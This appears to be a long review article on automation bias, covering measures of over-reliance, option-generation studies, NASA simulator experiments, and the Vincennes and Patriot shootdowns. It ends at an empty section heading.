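# Automation bias: over-trust in AI decision aids and the narrowing of the options people consider

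## Over-trust, under-trust and the search for options: terms and measures

A decision aid is a system that gives a person advice, a ranking or a warning but leaves the decision to them. A navigation app, for example, predicts whether the motorway or the back road will be quicker, and the driver chooses which to take. Pilots, radiologists and military officers also use decision aids, as does anyone who asks a chatbot a question and then decides what to do with the answer.

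People sometimes follow decision aids that are wrong. *Automation bias*, a term from flight-simulator research in the 1990s, means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants instead of checking it oneself. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore aids that would have helped. An aid can also influence a decision when everything it shows is correct. For example, a commuter shown two roads may not think of taking the train.

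Automation bias usually takes the form of one of two errors, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin define in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and civilians. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when a commuter follows a navigation app onto the motorway and into a traffic jam that the radio has been reporting for an hour. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the commuter doesn't realise the back road has iced over because the app shows no warning and they never look at the thermometer.

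Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and although they often go together, either can occur without the other. A commuter may follow an app they distrust because they are late, or trust the app and still listen to the radio. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a case-by-case record of decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which looks at how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting right advice. It defines *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Over-trust is the attitude that may lie behind over-reliance.

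*Algorithm aversion* is narrower than under-reliance. It means rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, when one would have taken the same advice from a person. A commuter who ignores the app, and would equally have ignored a neighbour's tip, is under-relying on good advice but has nothing against algorithms in particular. (Usage varies. Kahn and colleagues apply the term to anyone who rejects an algorithm's recommendation in favour of their own judgement.)

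### Counting right and wrong decisions

Much of the research on AI advice borrows its set-up from older studies of human advice, in which an "advisor" offers an answer and a "judge" decides what to do with it. Studies with AI as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and typically used systems that predict a single label. The judge either accepts or rejects that label, which is either right or wrong, so every decision falls into one of four cells.

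| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance on the aid | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

In the table, an app that shows no warning also counts as giving advice, in effect that the road is clear. Omission errors and commission errors therefore both go in the bottom-left cell.

On a task with two possible answers, the table gives a person's accuracy directly. Let *p* be the aid's accuracy, *a* the share of right advice that the person accepts, and *r* the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. Accepting right advice produces a right answer. So does rejecting wrong advice, since only one other answer is left. That gives

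accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

(With three or more possible answers, *r* has to shrink to the share of wrong advice that the person replaces with the right answer, which is harder than merely rejecting it.)

If a commuter accepts 80% of an app's right advice and rejects half of its wrong advice, and the app is right on 90 mornings out of 100, the commuter takes the quicker road on 72 of those 90 mornings and on 5 of the other 10, or 77 in total. A commuter who always follows the app takes the quicker road on 90. By rejecting some of the advice, the selective commuter avoids the slower road on 5 mornings but ends up on it on 18 others. If the app is right on only 60 mornings, the selective commuter takes the quicker road on 48 plus 20, or 68, and the commuter who always follows the app takes it on 60.

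The two strategies tie when overriding the app saves as many mornings as it loses, that is, when (1 − *p*) × *r* = *p* × (1 − *a*). Solving for *p* gives *r* / (*r* + 1 − *a*), here 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. If the app is more accurate than that, this commuter would do better to always follow it.

The obedient commuter accepts all wrong advice, which is the worst possible score for over-reliance, but still wins by 13 points with the 90% app. Accepting wrong advice is therefore not proof of bias by itself. A sensible person may do it if they know that the aid is usually right and cannot tell when it is wrong.

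People may even accept more errors as aids improve. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera, who reported in 2016 that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The formula would partly lead us to expect this, because the better the aid, the less there is to gain from checking it.

Blind acceptance is still not ideal. A commuter who accepted all of the 90% app's correct advice and caught half of its wrong advice would be right 95% of the time. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. That is reasonable for a commute but not for medicine, where missing a tumour can do far more harm than an unnecessary second scan, so checking can be worthwhile even with a very accurate aid.

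### What a proof of bias needs

Automation bias means giving the machine too much weight, so to prove it, researchers have to establish how much weight would have been right. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of *explainable AI* (methods that show users why a system gave its output), repeats a warning against drawing conclusions from measures of reliance that lack such a benchmark.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as a benchmark the payoff that a rational decision-maker could expect on the same task as the people in the experiment. It also defines reliance more narrowly than most work does, as the probability that a person follows the aid, and separates this from the person's skill at telling good advice from bad. Suppose that an app is right on 90 mornings out of 100, and that two commuters rely on it equally, each following it on 90 mornings. One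 ignores it on exactly the ten mornings when it is wrong and scores 100%, while the other ignores it on ten mornings at random and can expect about 82%. Persuading the second commuter to trust the app less would lower that expected score.

Some remedies are meant to help people pick out bad advice. These include explanations and *cognitive forcing*, an interface that makes people think before they can see or accept the advice. A general warning about over-trust may only make people follow the aid less often, whether it is right or wrong.

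The rational benchmark is hard to work out outside the laboratory because it requires knowing how reliable the aid is and what other information the person had. Researchers can instead keep the advice the same and change its source. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, people identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. If people accept wrong advice more readily from the algorithm than from the analyst, something about the machine is causing the difference. Equal acceptance doesn't rule out over-trust in the algorithm, because people may rely too much on human advice as well.

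Unaided performance is the other useful yardstick. Suppose half of the people in a study give a wrong answer that an aid recommended. If 40% of similar people without the aid give the same wrong answer, the aid accounts for only about ten of the fifty percentage points. Reporting only the 50% confuses the aid's influence with the difficulty of the question. Researchers can avoid this by asking each person for a first answer before showing the advice. However, answering first is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing, so people in such a study may rely on the aid less than they would at work.

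### Where the options come from

The commuter in these examples chooses between two roads that somebody else specified. In most experiments on decision-making, participants likewise choose from options that the experimenter supplies, as Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*. A person who has just missed a train, by contrast, has to think up ways of spending the time until the next one.

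Kalis and colleagues define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action that a person is considering but has not yet decided on. An option can be impossible, like a visit to a museum that turns out to be closed, and many possible actions never become options because nobody thinks of them. *Option generation* is the stage of a decision at which options come to mind, before the person compares them.

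People are not very good at searching for options, even without a decision aid. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reviews six years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. In the best-known task, students imagined they were on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time and wrote down every action that came to mind. The experimenters pooled the ideas, sorted them into a tree of general strategies and variations, and collected ratings of each action's usefulness, with the best scoring 100.

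The typical student wrote down about 11 actions, of which two or three scored above 45. The pooled tree contained 25 actions that scored above 45. Only 7% of students thought of the highest-rated one, improving the trolley and local transit systems, while 63% thought of a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was publicizing heavily at the time.

Paying students extra made little difference in a follow-up study. Those who could earn up to a dollar per action, depending on its quality, scored about the same as those who earned nothing extra. Those paid fifty cents per action regardless of quality did somewhat better, but all the groups still found only two or three good actions out of at least 25.

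The students also didn't realize how many good solutions they had missed. The median student thought that about three remained. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, a "silent" disease. The proposed explanation is that people use the same memory search to find options and to judge how many are left, so their estimate also leaves out the ideas they can't retrieve.

Twelve psychology graduate students were an exception to this pattern. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) gave them one problem they knew from the inside (how their department could keep attracting good graduate students) and one on which they had no special knowledge (how a penniless Canadian student, barred from working by immigration rules, could get by). Their lists were nearly complete on both. On the unfamiliar problem they averaged 8.0 major lines of action, against 4.9 for twelve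 undergraduates, and they scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for alternative uses of everyday objects. Engelmann and Gettys attribute the students' performance to a talent for *divergent thinking*, or producing many different ideas from one starting point, rather than to expertise. The groups were small, and no experts with average divergent-thinking ability took part, so the study does not establish what effect expertise has.

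People overlook their own goals in much the same way. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list what mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme, then showed them a master list of 28 objectives. The students ticked 13.6 on average, but had thought of fewer than half of those before seeing the list. Of the 62 students, 71% had missed at least one objective they later ranked in their top five. Even with a week for the task and a reminder partway through, 28 students choosing a summer internship still missed over half of their objectives.

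The internship students do not seem to have ticked every plausible objective on the list. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, not far below the 7.4 they gave to the ones they had thought of, while a bogus objective that the researchers slipped in got 2.9. The ratings do not show that any student would have picked a different internship, but people who forget a goal can easily overlook an option that would serve it. For example, a commuter who forgets that they would like to read on the way to work has one less reason to think of the train.

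In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) traced missing objectives to two causes: people consider too narrow a range of objectives, and they don't think deeply enough within that range. They found that giving people category names raised the number of objectives without lowering their quality. Challenging people to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing had the same effect, whereas showing them sample objectives helped less.

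Gettys reports something similar. People who saw general strategies for dealing with a shortage could turn them into specific actions, but people who saw specific actions had trouble working back to the general strategy and on to its other variations. It seems that people trying to think of something new tend to stay close to examples they have seen, which is called *fixation*.

In one of the Oklahoma experiments, two people in separate rooms worked on the parking problem at computers, and each saw the other's ideas as they came in. Both believed the ideas came from an experimental AI program. These pairs produced 41% more actions than the pooled lists of two people who had worked alone. But about two thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations of the partner's ideas, and the pairs' overall score was not significantly better.

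Outside suggestions are not always so barren. An earlier aid from the same laboratory searched a store of many people's associations and suggested possible explanations for a set of facts. Experts and non-experts both did substantially better with it. (Explanations are not actions, of course, but Gettys found the same shortage of ideas in both.)

Considering more options does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Take The First* (2003), the standard reference on this point, Johnson and Raab put athletes in a realistic sports situation and found that strategies which produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, summarise the idea: experts think of a few options that fit the situation and probably pick the first.

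This works only if good options come to mind early. In *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues followed 73 children aged 6 to 13, who came up with only a few options on a soccer task, the better ones first. In tennis, Murphy et al. found that players who thought of more options did worse when they watched video of the opponent, but not when they watched an animation and had to anticipate the shot from context alone. With the animation, good anticipation seemed to depend on having the relevant alternatives in mind.

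Practice probably explains a good part of the gap between the athletes and the parking committee. An experienced player has met many similar situations and first recalls the moves that worked. The Oklahoma students had never had to fix a parking shortage, and most of them came up with the idea in the newspaper. If this explanation is right, *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, would worsen quick first ideas as well as slow searches.

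The Oklahoma benchmark is also demanding. A committee needs one or two good actions rather than 25, so a short list does harm only if it omits an option better than any it includes, and counting the options cannot show whether it does.

### Bad weighing and missing options

A commuter who follows an app's advice to take the motorway, even though the radio is reporting a jam, has weighed the visible options badly. Never thinking of the train is a different problem, which the four-cell table doesn't measure. Someone who picked the quicker road on all 100 mornings would score 100%, even though the train might have saved them twenty minutes a day.

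To show that people weigh advice badly, researchers need cases with a known right answer, the aid's error rate and a benchmark for how far people should follow it. To show that an aid has reduced the options people consider, they need evidence of what people would have thought of without it, and the Oklahoma results indicate that this would be few options. An app that lists four routes may well add options for someone who would have thought of two, but someone who would have kept looking considers fewer if they stop because the list seems complete.

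The loss can also be impossible to see in any one person's work. The parking tree held 25 good actions because the students, who had two or three good ideas each, thought of different ones. If they had all drawn on a single source, each list might have been as good or better, but pooling the lists would have added very little. *Homogenization* means that what different people produce becomes more similar, even if each piece is good.

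Fixing one failure also does little to fix the other. Double-checking the app's travel times won't reveal the option of taking the train, and a longer list of routes won't help anyone notice that the times are wrong.

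## Flight simulator experiments: the first measurements of automation bias

In the early 1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California gave airline crews a simulated emergency in which the electronic aids pointed to the wrong engine. Mosier describes the scenario in *Myths of Expert Decision Making and Automated Decision Aids*. A twin-engine airliner takes off from San Francisco and probably sucks in birds. The fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly, the message "ENGINE FIRE" appears, and an electronic checklist for shutting that engine down opens automatically. On the ordinary engine instruments, however, the left engine falters and then recovers, while the right engine deteriorates rapidly. None of the electronic aids shows anything about the right engine, so a crew that follows the checklist is left flying on the worse engine.

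According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), Mosier, Palmer and Degani found in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) that 75% of crews shut the engine down when their checklist ticked off completed items automatically, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

Those percentages probably describe eight crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested three checklists in the Ames simulator with twelve crews from one airline: the automatic version, a paper version, and an electronic version on which the crew had to acknowledge each item. If the engine emergency was part of that test, as seems likely, and each checklist went to four crews, then three crews shut the engine down with one version and one crew did with the other. If the checklist had made no difference, and four of the eight crews would have shut the engine down whichever version they used, chance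 alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

The scenario also combines a commission error, shutting down the left engine, with an omission error, overlooking the right one. Researchers needed more people and many more events to measure each error separately.

### Eighty students and a hundred events

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same task without one. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

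Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit. Each sat alone at a computer and used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, a task that took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the button for the right radio frequency, and when a gauge moved into its red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge. If they didn't respond, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. Over eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds, each student faced 100 events, or about one every 40 seconds.

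Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It gave the right directive 88 times, failed to announce six events, and gave a wrong directive six times. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could check any directive by looking at another part of the screen.

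The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 41%. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. This confirms a figure that later summaries quote, that people with the aid caught 59% of these events and people without it caught 97%. (Skitka's own discussion gives 65% instead of 59%, which looks like a slip.)

The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one of them obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

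Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed.

| Events | Score with the aid | Score without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a right directive | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
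| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| **All 100** | **88.67** | **83.68** |

The 6.00 for the unaided students is inferred from their total. They never received the wrong directives, so they could not have followed them. The aid raised its users' scores by about eleven points on the ordinary events and lowered them by about six on the others, for a net gain of five.

A student who obeyed every directive and otherwise ignored the gauges would have scored 88, almost exactly the aided students' average. A student who matched the aided group on the events with correct directives and the unaided group on the other twelve would have scored about 95. The gauges were never wrong, so the aided students had the information they needed to do better.

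The 97% slightly overstates how well the unaided students did, because the experimenters counted any button press on the six unannounced events as a catch, even if it was the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the correct response counted, the unaided students scored 82%. But the experimenters scored both groups the same way on the six events, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the gap between them.

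The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability. After the experiment, they estimated on average that it had announced 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount. They still followed its wrong advice, so they over-relied on the aid without over-trusting it, at least as far as a questionnaire can measure trust.

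### Professional pilots and the fire that wasn't there

Students have no flying experience, so the experimenters also tested whether professional pilots would do the same. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, they triggered a false engine-fire message. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Aviation Today reported that nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

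Some of the pilots seem to have believed they had met this standard. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes a "phantom memory" in which pilots remembered seeing several indicators that confirmed the fire, and cited them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. The pilots may have misread the instruments at the time, or filled in the missing evidence later when asked to explain themselves. A questionnaire after the flight can't show which happened.

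By their own rule, the pilots acted on too little evidence. Studies of reliance often lack a benchmark like this rule. But every pilot had the automated warning, so the result does not show how many would have shut down the engine after a false alarm from another source, such as a colleague.

### What reduced the errors

Skitka next tested several remedies at once on 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in 48 pairs. The task was the same but half as long, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others that they *must*. A third group received the same order and an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

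Only explaining the errors to students helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who received the explanation obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to check and 3.84 for those who knew only that they could. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka does not report how many correct directives each group obeyed, so the explanation may have taught students to spot bad advice or may have made them follow the aid less often overall.

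A second crew member made no significant difference to either error. Besides watching the instruments, however, the co-pilots in this experiment had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A co-pilot who only had to check the aid might have caught more. In a parallel study at Ames, two-person professional crews also made automation-bias errors, but that study did not compare them with pilots working alone.

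Holding people accountable for their performance gave better results, at least with students. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The experimenters decided who was held accountable, so the comparison is good evidence that accountability reduced the errors.

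The evidence from pilots is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tried to make pilots feel accountable, but found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. But feeling accountable may not cause the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. It may also be hard for an experimenter to make pilots more accountable, since they already answer for their passengers' safety every working day.

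### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. If the aid has been right many times in a row, a person saves work by relying on its next message instead of looking at the gauges. Time pressure makes this shortcut more attractive. In a 2007 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who met conflicting information took longer to make a diagnosis and double-checked more. When they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

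Saving effort on one job can be sensible when a person has better uses for their attention. The 1999 experiment offers some evidence that the aided students weren't doing this. They tracked the target no better than the unaided students, although moving their attention from the gauges to the joystick should have improved their tracking, and they reported putting in just as much effort.

Another explanation is that people tend to obey authorities and may regard a computer as an authority that knows more than they do. Someone who defers to the aid can see that the gauge contradicts it and still follow the aid. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, similarly distinguish failing to check from following an aid against evidence one already has. In *Accountability and automation bias*, omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, while commission errors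 came partly from neglecting information and partly from believing that the aid's judgement was superior. These different causes may explain why teaching students about the errors made them less obedient but no more watchful.

People may also treat the aid as a colleague and leave part of the job to it, as they do when working with other people, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an everyday object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so they may have been describing what they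 had done rather than why they did it.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias mainly in terms of attention. In their account, a person with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them, and so has reason to check a task less often when an aid handles it well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they get no sign that they are checking too rarely, and they check even less. When the aid eventually fails, they are attending to something else and miss the problem. The same process can produce commission errors, because a person may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows.

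This account does not assume that people are lazy or that they especially respect computers. It also fits a pattern in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review, in which people who only had to watch an automated system tended to notice its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many of them. Both experts and novices were susceptible, and practice did not eliminate the problem.

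### Bainbridge and the job that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But according to the vigilance research she cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

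Taking over is hard too, because operators lose skills they no longer practise, and the situations in which the machine fails are often difficult. Better automation makes both problems worse by giving the operator less to notice and less to practise on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

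The aid turned the students' active search of the map and gauges into something closer to the long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge describes, although their trials were short and the joystick kept them busy throughout. Without the aid, a student had to spot an event about every 40 seconds. With it, an event that the aid had not announced came along only about once every 11 minutes.

### How far the results carry

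The 1999 experiment gives good evidence that having the aid made students miss events they would otherwise have caught, but it is less clear why. The aided students had extra messages to read, and the unaided students got constant practice in scanning the gauges. Either difference could lead to omission errors even in people who don't particularly trust machines. A control group with an equally busy display of irrelevant messages would have helped to separate distraction from reliance.

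The commission errors had no control group, since students without the aid had no directives to follow, and no group received the same wrong directives from a person. The 65% error rate therefore shows that students followed bad instructions despite having perfect information in front of them, but not that they did so because the instructions came from a computer.

The experimenters also planted all of the failures, 12 in 100 events, and few people would keep using a cockpit system that failed so often. Rarer failures would give a real crew fewer chances to go wrong but also less reason to stay alert, so the laboratory rates can't be applied directly to working aircraft. The rates differ even between similar experiments. The students in the second study missed 31% of unannounced events, compared with 41% in the first. Course credit is also a weak incentive compared with survival, although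 records of real failures, such as those involving air-defence crews, are also imperfect evidence.

Systematic reviews indicate that the effect extends beyond one simulator. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in *Automation bias* (2012), found 74 relevant studies across several fields, with a focus on health care. When they pooled the few clinical studies with comparable data, wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no aid. The students' omission errors rose much more, from 3% to 41%, but students without an aid missed almost nothing, whereas many clinicians in such studies would have got the case wrong by themselves. Possible remedies in the review included training, accountability, and giving users information instead of a recommendation.

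In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even in people doing a single task, which challenges the view that it arises only when people do several at once. Typically, the single task was to diagnose a problem rather than monitor a display, and checking the aid's answer was mentally demanding. The effort of checking can explain the bias in these cases, where no other task competed for attention. Lyell and Coiera could not say with much confidence how common the bias is, because studies reported it in very different ways and few tested whether people with an aid made significantly more errors than people without one.

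## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns: what went wrong between crew and machine

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner, which was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Writers on automation bias disagree about whether the crew trusted the ship's computers too much or too little.

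The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays that tracks aircraft and guides missiles towards them. Magnetic tapes recorded its sensor data second by second. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

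The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Iran's military also used the airport and had recently moved F-14s there. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. An operator on the ship labelled the new radar track "unknown-assumed enemy".

Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 sent the code 6760 in Mode III throughout. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, so the reply fitted an airliner but didn't prove that the aircraft was one. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor supervising identification reported a Mode II reply, which only military aircraft send. The code was 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another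 crew member put that label on the ship's large screens.

The Mode II reply probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor's readout showed replies from one area of sky, and the operator had to move that area by hand. It apparently stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day could have carried a signal to the ship from a military plane on the ground. The main Aegis computers never linked a Mode II reply to Flight 655, and when another crew member queried the aircraft again, he or she received only a Mode III reply.

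The second mistake was about altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who kept the officers informed over an internal voice circuit began to report that it was descending, when it was still climbing. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, but the captain's air-warfare adviser had a small readout that would have shown the climb. The adviser passed on the report without checking it, and later explained that the people making it had always been reliable. Captain Will Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

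| | Aegis data at launch | Crew's report later that day |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft type** | None, apart from the crew's own label | F-14 |
| **IFF reply** | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |
| **Altitude** | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| **Speed** | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The first official account repeated some of these errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

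### Did the crew believe Aegis or reject it?

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, use the Vincennes shootdown as an example of automation bias. They write that Aegis misidentified the airliner as an F-14 and that nobody in the command crew of eighteen disagreed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose experiment compares cadets with civilians, use the same shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. They cite Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

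The investigation supports neither account where the aircraft's identity is concerned, because Aegis gave the crew no identification to accept or reject. In his endorsement of the report, Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a human judgment. The system recorded a code that an airliner would send, but American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use the same mode and follow civilian routes. A person then called the aircraft an F-14.

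Nor did everybody agree. One officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, two crew members recalled identifying a regular civilian flight, and the captain recalled judging that the aircraft was no threat. (The *Sides* had an easier decision, since the aircraft was not heading straight for it.)

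Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are closer to the truth on altitude. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. But this was not clearly algorithm aversion, since nothing in the record shows that anyone read the correct altitude and refused to believe it. The adviser relied on colleagues instead of looking at the readout.

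The mistaken F-14 report looks more like automation bias, because the supervisor accepted a stray reading from an electronic device without question. Once the label was on the large screens, other people may also have thought the system itself had identified the aircraft, although the investigation does not establish this.

The investigators could not explain why anyone reported a descent. They suggested that the sailor had misread the display, or had called out the range and been misheard. Navy medical staff proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Three other people supported the report of a descent, but perhaps not independently. Memory was also unreliable. One of them remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the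 sea.

Other gaps in the record matter more for deciding between the two accounts. Investigators never confirmed where the Mode II signal came from. They could not recover what the captain and two other senior officers did at their consoles, and the public version of the report omits many passages. The military was also investigating itself, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the future of Aegis. But testimony from the *Sides* supported the tapes on the Mode III code and the climb.

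It is also unclear whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would still have counted as potentially hostile.

Crowe also wrote that Aegis performed as designed, but the design may have been part of the problem. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents to the way the military buys software. Contractors build it to a fixed specification, and operators try it only when changes have become expensive. Two features of Aegis fit this argument. Its large screens did not show altitude, and its IFF readout did not follow the aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both. Still, sailors might not have found these flaws even if they had tested the system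 earlier.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

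The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

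The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This was a commission error, but the crew had little evidence against the computer's classification. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault that its aircrew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. (The inquiry's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" refers to this isolation from headquarters, not to the firing mode.) Unlike the students in the flight-simulator experiments, who had accurate gauges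 in front of them, the Patriot crew had only one independent check, and it seemed to confirm the mistake.

The F/A-18 shootdown happened differently. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied both accidents for the Army, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. Hawley believes the Patriot missile searched for a target that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead.

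French and Lindsay, drawing on Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, attribute both losses to soldiers who were unwilling to use their veto against the computer. That describes the Tornado case better than the F/A-18 case, because the officer in the latter had not yet decided to fire and either did not know or forgot what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair and based on hindsight.

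### What the inquiries blamed

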